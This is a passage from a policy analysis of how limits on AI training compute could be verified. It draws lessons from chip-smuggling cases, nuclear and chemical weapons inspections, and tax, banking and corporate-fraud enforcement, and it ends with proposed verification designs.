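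A third source would help analysts test whether the first two depend on each other. Trade statistics are more independent of both. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. But national totals don't identify individual schemes, so analysts can't match them to a list. The shipment records that C4ADS used are better for matching because they name companies.

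Even a good estimate of the number of schemes would be little help in estimating the number of chips. The Super Micro case alone accounts for about half of the H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, so one more scheme of that size would add more to the total than ten like the Florida case.

### The schemes nobody found

The known cases can't show how often each check succeeds, because schemes that evaded every check are missing from them. Suppose 20 smuggling rings use careless paperwork and 80 use convincing paperwork, and customs officers catch half of the careless rings and none of the others. All ten known cases would involve careless paperwork, and customs checks would appear to work well even though 90 of the 100 rings had escaped.

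The same problem affects comparisons between tools. A tool that appears in many indictments may be good at detecting smuggling, or it may only be good at producing evidence for a court. American prosecutors are also more likely to see schemes that involve American companies, citizens or banks. In March 2026, for example, they charged three people who allegedly sought chips from a Californian supplier for shipment through Thailand, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Prosecutors would find fewer traces of a scheme run entirely in Asia.

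Smugglers who sell to strangers also have to advertise, which is how CNAS found its 132 listings and why reporters could interview dealers. A government or company that wanted chips for its own secret training run would not need to advertise. Epoch AI acknowledges that it is harder for journalists to learn about purchases that the final users arrange themselves, which it assumes account for about 18% of smuggled chips. These purchases most resemble what a verifier of a training limit would have to find, but the known cases contain the least evidence about them.

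## How nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors combine tools

Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have had to look for secret programmes run by governments. Verifying a limit on AI training is more like that than like catching chip smugglers, since most known smugglers were traders.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. These checks are called safeguards. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), non-proliferation treaties commit all but ten countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. Countries bound by these treaties declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and the IAEA checks whether the declarations are accurate.

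The basic method is accounting. A plant's operator records what arrives, leaves and remains, and inspectors check these records by counting items, weighing containers and measuring samples. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory, which can find microscopic particles of uranium and measure how enriched they are. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and weapons use about 90%.

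None of this helps much if the inspectors are in the wrong place. To look for undeclared sites, the agency studies satellite images, trade data and scientific publications. Baker notes that the agency also depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and better satellites.

In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 field verifications, took nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It made only slightly more field verifications worldwide than the 2,650 visits a year that Parshall's sampling rule requires to find one large hidden training run in the United States.

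Nuclear inspectors prepare for tricks that resemble those of chip smugglers. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists false records, tampering with cameras, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant for an inspection. An operator can also remove small amounts of material over a long period, much as a data centre could falsely report a few chips as broken every month.

### How much material, and how quickly

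Nuclear inspectors plan their work around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone could possibly make an explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. The International Atomic Energy Agency also estimates the conversion time, how long a country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon if it had the factories ready and the other components already made.

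| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional goal for detecting its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as a pure compound | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

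The agency can relax the goals in the last column for countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. Even the strictest goal doesn't guarantee a timely warning, because a well-prepared country could convert stolen metal in ten days and inspectors might not notice for a month.

The agency sets detection targets in a separate plan for each country, such as the required chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. In the glossary's example of a single check, inspectors count fresh fuel items and test enough of them to have a 50% chance of detecting a gross defect. That check would be weak on its own, but a diversion it missed might also break a seal or leave a gap in the accounts.

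### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and found all the highly enriched fuel for its research reactors there. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working on an undeclared weapons programme, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha. They were enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned, and were also developing centrifuges.

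The inspectors went only to agreed points in declared buildings. The agency could have asked for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information on where to look and never asked for one in Iraq.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to the whole country, and evidence came from several sources. American laboratories found traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of foreign hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha. A defector described Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme, and American intelligence provided images of large equipment that Iraq was moving from place to place. In June inspectors tracked the equipment to a military site near Fallujah. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while the inspectors photographed trucks driving away with it.

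Iraq admitted the enrichment work in July. In September inspectors in Baghdad found documents on weapon design, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days because they refused to give the documents back.

Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in 1995. Iraq then admitted for the first time that in August 1990 it had begun a crash effort to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors were checking. The war stopped the work, but inspections were months apart, so Iraq might otherwise have finished extracting the uranium before anyone noticed that fuel was missing.

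Iraq's declaration was therefore mostly correct about the material inspectors saw, but far from complete. Baker writes that the safeguards of that period repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that Iraq's near success persuaded governments to strengthen the safeguards.

The agency soon applied what it had learned in North Korea, where its samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite images then pointed to two sites that probably held the missing waste. When the agency asked to inspect them, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency had detected a false declaration by combining samples with intelligence, but it couldn't make the country open the sites.

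### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency began a review called Programme 93+2, which looked for ways to check that countries' nuclear declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could carry out some of the resulting measures under its existing powers. The others needed new legal authority from each country, and these became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

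A country that adopts the protocol declares its nuclear material and also its uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. To hide a weapons programme, the country has to keep a false story consistent across all these declarations and visits.

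The agency also began to assess each country as a whole. Analysts list the technically plausible routes the country could take to obtain one significant quantity, without judging whether it intends to. One route in the glossary starts with declared used fuel, continues with secret reprocessing at a declared plant, and ends with conversion to metal at an undeclared site. Inspectors can concentrate on the most important steps, because a country taking such a route has to hide every step.

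If the agency finds no sign of diversion, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared material anywhere, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It may then inspect some declared plants less often. The IAEA (2020) reports that by 2019 it had written plans of this kind for 131 countries, which held 97% of the material under safeguards in countries with comprehensive agreements.

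Some governments, including Russia's, worried that assessing countries individually would leave too much to the IAEA's judgement. The agency's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) responded to member states' requests for clarification. A fixed schedule treats all countries alike, but it spends inspectors' time on countries that give no cause for concern.

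Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards where the Additional Protocol has been in force, or of the strongest systems for verifying missile limits and nuclear test bans. But Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under each system, so the evidence is limited. A system that missed 63% of violations would still have a 5% chance of catching three out of three. The record would also omit any violation that nobody discovered.

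### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which Western intelligence agencies probably already knew about. When inspectors visited in February 2003, they found that Iran was building an enrichment plant for about 50,000 centrifuges.

The construction alone did not clearly break the rules, because Iran's agreement at the time required it to provide a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran then accepted a newer rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires notice as soon as a government decides to build.

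Iran said it had not yet tested centrifuges with uranium. Inspectors wanted to take samples at a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric, but Iran delayed them until August 2003 and renovated the building first. They still found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

Sampling also helped clear Iran of a more serious suspicion. Some of the particles were highly enriched, which Iran blamed on contaminated second-hand parts from abroad. The agency obtained centrifuge parts from Pakistan for comparison, and in 2005 it concluded that the results on balance supported Iran's explanation for most of these particles.

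The second plant, Fordow, is inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the agency about it in September 2009, days before the leaders of the United States, Britain and France exposed it. Their intelligence services had watched it for years. Iran had gone back to the 180-day rule in 2007 and argued that, under that rule, it had declared the plant early. The agency replied that a country can't change the rule on its own.

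Once Fordow was under safeguards, inspectors could find changes there themselves. On an unannounced visit in January 2023, they discovered that Iran had altered the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling them. Samples then taken from the plant contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Iran blamed brief fluctuations, and the agency later said this explanation was not inconsistent with the evidence.

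Routine inspections found neither plant. Outside information supplied the address, inspectors then got inside, and samples tested what Iran told them.

### Losing the layers together

Iran's cooperation with the agency has since collapsed, in stages.

| Date | What the agency lost |
| --- | --- |
| February 2021 | Visits under the Additional Protocol, early notice of new plants, and access to centrifuge workshops |
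| June 2022 | Cameras installed under the 2015 nuclear deal |
| June 2025 | All field work, after Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites |
| November 2025 | An agreement reached in Cairo on how inspections would resume |
| February 2026 | Field work again, after new American and Israeli attacks |

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the first attacks began. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. This is consistent with agency head Rafael Grossi's estimate, reported in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), that Iran could make as many as ten bombs if it chose to. The agency traditionally aims to detect the removal of such material within one month, but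 by November 2026 it had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile for 17 months.

The agency continued to receive satellite images because collecting them doesn't require Iran's permission. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran did not agree. The images could not show whether the vehicles had carried uranium away.

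A declaration is of little use if inspectors can't check it. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, also at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The agency still "does not know" the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential report of 13 November quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

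Both the attacks and Iran's own decisions caused these losses. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025 and says that the attacks and continuing threats make normal safeguards impracticable. But 13 of its 22 declared facilities escaped the June 2025 attacks, and in the months before the June 2026 report inspectors reached only the Bushehr power plant. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Bushehr was also the only place they inspected in the quarter before the agency's November board meeting. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States argue in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that there is no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out.

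Accounts, seals, cameras, samples and inspections all need the host country's consent and a site that is safe to enter, so they all fail if either is lost.

The response was slow even though the evidence was public. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain undeclared material and activities. The board then repeatedly postponed reporting this to the Security Council to give Iran more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On 9 September 2026, it voted 23 to 3 to report the finding. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action by the Council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action unlikely.

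### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers many dangerous chemicals that also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by their danger and their civilian use. Countries declare the plants that make or use significant amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit a selection. Before the Covid pandemic, they carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, and several thousand plants were open to inspection.

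Countries also declare their imports and exports of listed chemicals, so the OPCW can compare the two sides of each trade. The figures often disagree for innocent reasons similar to those that affect server statistics, and because the two countries may treat mixtures differently.

On paper, the convention has a stronger tool for undeclared sites than the nuclear treaty does. Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. That country gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and it can negotiate what they see at the site. The OPCW's executive council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority.

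No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. One explanation is that the threat of inspection deters violations or persuades countries to settle doubts in private. Another is that requests are too risky. The accuser might have to reveal intelligence sources, and if the inspectors arrived too late and found nothing, the accused country could say it had been cleared. It might also respond with a challenge of its own.

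Syria's case is hard to explain by deterrence alone. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW experts soon found gaps in its declaration, and investigators later blamed its forces for further chemical attacks. Other members had strong grounds to request a challenge inspection but did not. They relied instead on special investigation teams, which could examine victims, samples and munitions without one. The availability of these teams is a third explanation, and probably part of the answer.

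An AI agreement that relied on governments to request every challenge inspection could have the same problem. The agreement might work better if the inspectorate could start these inspections itself, or if it made some short-notice visits at random, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

### Comparing nuclear material with AI chips

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying AI rules through chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. The comparison is encouraging in some ways and discouraging in others.

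| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Which is easier to verify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | Often powder, liquid or gas, measured with some error | Separate objects with serial numbers | Chips |
| Source | A country can mine and enrich its own uranium | A few factories make most advanced chips | Chips |
| Physical traces | Radiation, and particles that remain for years | Heat and power use, mostly while running | Nuclear material |
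| Civilian use | Mainly reactors and research | Millions of chips in ordinary computing | Nuclear material |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | A few years | Chips, in the long run |
| Product of a violation | A physical weapon | A file that anyone can copy | Nuclear material |

Being able to count chips, rather than having to measure a material, is a bigger advantage than it may seem. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the accounts alone could never rule out a diversion. A correct count of 40,000 chips has no such uncertainty.

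The concentration of chip factories would also help in a case like Iran's. If a country expelled inspectors, records in Taiwan and South Korea would still show roughly how many chips it had received, and suppliers could stop sending more. Nobody abroad has an equivalent record of Iran's enriched uranium, because Iran produces it domestically. This advantage would be much smaller against China, which makes its own AI chips.

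The lack of lasting traces is a serious disadvantage in monitoring AI chips. Uranium particles remained at Kalaye Electric after it was renovated, but an evader who carries 3,000 chips out of a warehouse leaves only empty racks and a large electricity connection. Instead of environmental sampling, verifiers would have to rely on power records, protected logs and witnesses, all of which need to be in place before the violation.

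Chips could have their own significant quantity, such as the number that could complete a forbidden training run within a year. That is about 7,900 H100s if the limit is 10^26 FLOP, or 790 if it is 10^25. The number would have to fall along with the legal limit as algorithms improved, whereas the nuclear figures rest on physics and have changed little in decades.

The detection goal would also have to be short. A 96-day run might overlap with only one or two quarterly inspections, and the operator could pause it for each visit. The 15 months between the board's finding on Iran and its report to the Security Council is long enough for four such runs in a row. An AI agreement would therefore need to settle in advance what happens after a serious flag, including who can cut off chip supplies and how soon.

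Nuclear inspectors may have to reconstruct decades of production, because old plutonium is still usable. Chips age quickly and become less competitive, so a hidden stockpile of them matters less over time if the verifier controls new supplies. During the first few years, however, a hidden stockpile could be the easiest way to break the rule.

Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting chips would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less, as long as the rules cover only compute-intensive development in data centres and ordinary chips can't be used to get around them. Secrecy would be a harder obstacle. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, but says researchers still had to develop the methods that AI inspections would need to protect private information.

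Later work on hidden data centres weakens the optimistic case. Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, each larger than the significant quantity calculated above for 10^26 FLOP. If they are right, AI verification could inspect declared sites well and still miss hidden ones, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq before 1991.

The lesson from Iraq applies to AI with little change, so an agreement should give inspectors the right to look beyond declared sites from the beginning. The lesson from Natanz also applies. If Iran had been required to give notice when it decided to build the plant, keeping it secret would itself have been a violation. A similar rule for AI could require a company to declare a large data centre before construction starts, so that satellites can photograph the inside while the building is unfinished.

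Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly. The strongest nuclear systems all followed weaker ones, and safeguards grew from covering research reactors to covering every nuclear facility in a country. Copying this history is risky because expansion often followed a failure. Iraq's nuclear programme was discovered before the country had a bomb, but only after a war that Iraq had started for other reasons. A verifier that missed a training run might not get a similar second chance, because the finished model could already have been copied.

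## How tax, banking and company-fraud enforcement combine tools

Tax authorities, banks and securities regulators handle thousands or millions of cases, so researchers have measured how their tools work together. In a few studies, the researchers even assigned audits or warnings at random. They can't measure how much each tool adds in weapons inspections, because inspectors know of too few violations.

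### Income that someone else reports

In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds report most people's income directly to the tax authority. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested how much this matters, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The auditors found evasion of well under 1% on income that a third party had reported, compared with around 40% on income that only the taxpayer reported. Because third parties reported about 95% of all income, total evasion was about 2%.

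The next year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, threatening some with a certain audit and others with a 50% chance of one. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to report more of the income that nobody else reported. Neither had any effect on income that third parties reported, because there was almost no evasion left there to deter.

The 40% figure is probably too low, because cash work may leave nothing for an auditor to find. People who dislike paying tax may also choose work that nobody reports, in which case the records would account for less of the compliance. But the amount of self-reported income predicted evasion much better than personal characteristics such as sex or marital status did, which suggests that opportunity matters more than temperament.

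American figures show the same pattern. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) measures the tax gap, which is the tax that people owe but don't pay voluntarily and on time. The table shows three of the income categories from the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024).

| Income | Examples | Share misreported | Tax lost in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third party reports it and withholds tax | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
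| Third party reports it but withholds nothing | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% | $22 billion |
| Little or no third-party reporting | Sole traders, farms, rents | 55% | $179 billion |

The misreporting rates come from audits of tax returns for 2014 to 2016, adjusted for evasion that the auditors probably missed. The IRS projected the 2022 losses by assuming that people's behaviour hadn't changed since then. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS has delayed an update due in autumn 2025. The 2022 projections were still the latest in November 2026.

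Misreporting also includes honest mistakes. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that deliberate fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, while the IRS puts the total tax gap at $696 billion. The two estimates use different methods, but the comparison suggests a good part of the gap may come from carelessness or late payment. Third-party records prevent mistakes as well as lies, so their effect on determined cheats may be smaller than the table implies.

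### Receipts and the threat of an audit

Value added tax (VAT) gives companies a reason to create records about each other. Suppose a Chilean carpenter sells a table to a shop for $1,000 plus the country's 19% VAT. The shop wants a receipt because it can deduct the $190 from its own VAT bill. The carpenter would rather not issue one, because it creates evidence that they owe the $190. Because their interests conflict, the two would find it hard to agree on a false record. A consumer who later buys the table from the shop can't deduct the VAT, so they have no tax reason to ask for a receipt.

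Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested whether this trail of receipts deters evasion. In two mailings, in December 2008 and five months later, the Chilean tax authority warned about 102,000 randomly chosen firms that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Another 306,600 firms received no letter. The median VAT payment among warned firms rose by about 12% after the first mailing, then fell back to the level of the other firms over about 15 months. A neutral letter about the authority's website had no such effect, so firms were responding to the threat of an audit and not just to receiving a letter.

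The response came almost entirely from sales to consumers, which lack a paper trail. Among firms that sold both to consumers and to other businesses, the letter raised the chance that a firm declared more consumer sales than a year earlier by 1.33 percentage points. For sales to other businesses, the increase was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Receipts make evasion easier for an auditor to prove, so if firms had been evading equally on both kinds of sale, they should have responded more where receipts existed. They responded less, most likely because they were already declaring most of those sales. Pomeranz can't rule out from this experiment alone that the two kinds of sale differ in some other way that affects the response.

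A second experiment tested the mechanism directly. The authority chose 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms with suspicious tax returns and told half of them to expect an audit. It later audited firms from both halves and recorded whom they traded with. The chance of declaring more VAT than a year earlier rose by about 4.3 percentage points among the warned firms' suppliers, but didn't rise among the warned firms' customers. This is the pattern expected from the conflict of interest, because a firm that starts keeping honest books wants receipts from its suppliers.

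Because of an earthquake and administrative delays, the authority audited only 27% of these firms. The result is probably still sound, because the audited firms in the two halves were similar, except for a somewhat higher share of farms among the warned ones.

The trail of receipts had done little to stop these firms from evading tax until the authority threatened to check it. For this reason, Pomeranz says it is misleading to call VAT "self-enforcing", as people usually do. Good records reduce what an additional audit can achieve for any one transaction, but they make audits more powerful across the economy because a threat to one firm also changes what its suppliers declare.

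### Layers against money laundering

Banks and governments combine several tools to stop criminals from disguising the source of their money. Suppose a trafficker wants to move $5 million through a trading company. When the company opens an account, the bank has to find out who owns it and what it sells. The bank can compare the stated owner with an ownership register, if the country has one. It uses software to flag payments that don't fit the stated business, and its staff send the government a suspicious activity report on any they can't explain. Government examiners check whether the bank is doing all this properly.

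The later layers depend on the first. The software can't flag a payment as odd for a furniture importer if the bank has wrongly recorded the importer as a shipbroker. An investigator who receives a report about a shell company also needs to know who owns it.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this first layer in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted an untraceable company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms that set up companies, in over 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, firms didn't ask for proper proof of identity, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents. Reminding firms of the international rules didn't make them more careful, and offering extra money made them less careful. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

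Ownership registers have had a similar weakness. The United Kingdom opened a public register in 2016 but did not make identity checks compulsory until November 2025. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a new duty to report their owners. That exemption covers companies like Hao Global, the Texas firm that operated from a vacant office and bought Nvidia chips for smuggling.

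Banks' transaction monitoring can fail for years without drawing attention. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024, prosecutors said about 92% of its transaction volume had gone unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. One laundering network moved more than $470 million through the bank and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

About €200 billion from foreign customers passed through Danske Bank's branch in Estonia between 2007 and 2015, much of it suspicious. Howard Wilkinson, a manager at the branch, warned the bank's headquarters in December 2013 after noticing that a British customer was moving large sums even though its filings at the UK company registry showed a dormant business. Anyone at the bank could have compared the two records, but the mismatch was found only because Wilkinson was curious enough to check. The bank took about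 two more years to close most of the foreign customers' accounts.

### How much money the layers catch

Governments recover very little laundered money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze much less than 1% of it, and probably around 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that EU countries ultimately confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014.

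These percentages are uncertain because nobody knows how much criminals earn. They also cover only recovery, the last step, and so leave out other effects of the controls. A bank may refuse a suspicious customer, and some criminals may give up or pay launderers more. Still, even if the true recovery rate were ten times the UN's figure, criminals would keep 98% of the money.

The volume of reports is part of the problem. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions and found that their software and staff raised about 16 million alerts in 2017, which led to about 640,000 reports. At the typical institution, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. If that share held across all 19 institutions, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

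The banks have an interest in showing that the reporting system wastes their time, and investigators may use a report without telling the bank. A report that nobody reads when it arrives can also become useful years later if its subject becomes a suspect. But the banks' incentives favour quantity. The economist Előd Takáts models this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but pays almost nothing for a useless report. Raising the fine makes the bank report more, until the government can no longer tell which reports deserve attention. In the model, lower fines or a small fee for each report can give the government more useful information.

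### Who exposes company fraud

Auditors, regulators and investors watch the accounts of large companies. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who first revealed each one. The table covers the cases that the company's management didn't disclose.

| Who exposed the fraud | Approximate share |
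| --- | --- |
| Employees | 17% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Others, including analysts, short sellers and customers | 40% |

Auditors and the securities regulator, whose jobs include looking for false accounts, together exposed about a sixth of these cases. Employees exposed as many, although it isn't their job and they often suffer for it. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

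Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and the government pays for a lot of health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in industries where this reward was unavailable, though other differences between the industries may explain part of the gap.

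A 10% share of exposed frauds doesn't mean that auditors detect 10% of all frauds. Auditors may deter some companies from attempting fraud, and the table can't include those cases. Removing auditors also wouldn't necessarily leave 10% of the frauds hidden, since a journalist or an employee might have exposed some of them later.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by the same researchers, studies undetected fraud using the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms. All of Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for Andersen's mistakes, and investors and journalists were watching too. If Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, any higher rate of exposed fraud among them must come from the closer scrutiny.

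If, for example, closer scrutiny exposes fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients while ordinary checks expose it at 1% of other companies, then ordinary checks find at most a third of frauds, because the closer scrutiny may also have missed some. Dyck and colleagues' actual estimate is also about a third, and they conclude that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Epoch AI used the one-third estimate to help set its detection rate for chip smuggling.

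*When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) tested the role of journalists more directly. It found that after local American newspapers closed, penalties for violations at nearby company sites rose by about 15%, which suggests that the newspapers had been deterring misconduct as well as reporting it.

### Applying the lessons to AI chips

Independent records make lying harder, audits add most where those records are sparse, and insiders find things that documents don't show. Each would work for AI chips under some conditions, but a government that breaks the rules can remove many of those conditions.

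| Mechanism | Against a company or smuggling ring | Against a state that controls its banks and auditors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent records | Strong for the first sale, weaker after each resale | Only records held abroad are independent |
| Audits where records are thin | Useful for old chips, resold chips and declared workloads | Useful only if the state admits auditors |
| Insiders | Rewards and legal protection can help | Mostly people who have left, and foreign suppliers |

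The first sale of a chip resembles a wage because a large company records it in its accounts. Nvidia and a handful of other designers supply most AI chips, so a verifier could collect their sales records far more easily than a tax authority collects reports from millions of employers. After a few resales, the chip is more like cash income, because a reseller in a country with weak company checks may be the only party that knows where it went.

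A chip sale also lacks the conflict of interest between buyer and seller that makes VAT receipts trustworthy, because a smuggler's supplier and customer both gain from a false record. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that people on the seller's side helped the buyer deceive the auditors. A rule could create a conflict by keeping the seller responsible for a chip until the next owner accepts it in the registry, which would give the seller a reason to have the true buyer sign. Manufacturers could also refuse to repair unregistered chips, which would give buyers a reason to register them.

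Chile's experience is encouraging for companies that want to keep their business records private. Most Chilean firms kept handwritten books that the authority saw only during an audit, yet the receipts deterred evasion. A data-centre operator could likewise keep detailed records on site and give the verifier a much shorter declaration. The threat of a check would have to be credible, which it was not for the small rural firms in the second experiment.

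The Danish results suggest that auditors should spend little effort rechecking new chips whose sale, delivery and location already match in independent records. They should look instead at old stock, resold chips and, above all, what the chips are computing. An operator's statement about its workloads is like self-reported income unless it can be checked against power-meter readings or protected logs. Without such evidence, an audit may achieve little. Pomeranz notes, for example, that auditors typically can't work out afterwards how much VAT a shop evaded by not giving its customers receipts.

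Andersen's collapse is a reason to change auditors from time to time. A new auditor has no earlier judgement to defend and hasn't had time to become friendly with the company. The change would help most if the verifier, not the company, chose the replacement.

Chip monitoring could probably avoid generating as many reports as banks do, because there are far fewer transactions. If suppliers sold 10 million AI chips in a year in orders averaging 1,000 chips, the verifier would have 10,000 orders to examine, compared with the banks' 4.6 million suspicious activity reports. But requiring banks to flag possible chip purchases could recreate the problem, particularly if they faced heavy fines for missing one. It would be simpler to ask the few sellers for complete records than to ask thousands of banks to guess which payments are for chips.

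A state can defeat many of these layers at once. Suppose five sources each have an independent 30% chance of exposing an illegal chip purchase: a country's banks, customs service, electricity company and auditors, and a foreign supplier's records. Together they would detect 83% of illegal purchases by a private company. If the government were the buyer and could order the four domestic bodies to lie, only the foreign records would remain, and detection would fall to 30%. If the chips came from the country's own factories, detection could fall to zero.

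Insiders are harder for a state to control completely, but the American system of rewarding them depends on a court that will pay and an employer that can't imprison them. Wilkinson could take his concerns about Danske to the Danish and European parliaments, whereas an engineer on a secret government project may have to leave the country before reporting concerns.

Tax authorities can also accept failures that a verifier of a training limit can't. The IRS counts on receiving 85% of tax voluntarily and on time, and each remaining evader costs the government relatively little. A monitoring system that accounted for 99% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would do far better than the IRS but still miss 200,000. These would probably belong to many different owners, but a state that managed to gather them in one place could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two weeks.

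## Proposals for a complete system and the objections to them

Several research groups have designed complete systems for verifying limits on AI training. They use largely the same tools but disagree about which ones an agreement could rely on, whom each country would have to trust, and how small a group of chips the rules should cover.

### The main designs

Baker and colleagues propose six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Satellite images are only a supplement. Each layer should be sufficient alone, so a country that distrusts the maker of its rival's chips could rely on taps and sensors that both sides have examined. The layers that depend on people could start soonest.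 Evaders could probably get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress on many unsolved problems.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues put less trust in evidence from personnel. They think it could support other checks but is less suitable as the only means of verifying an agreement. The study of company fraud described earlier gives some support to this view, since employees exposed only about 17% of the cases.

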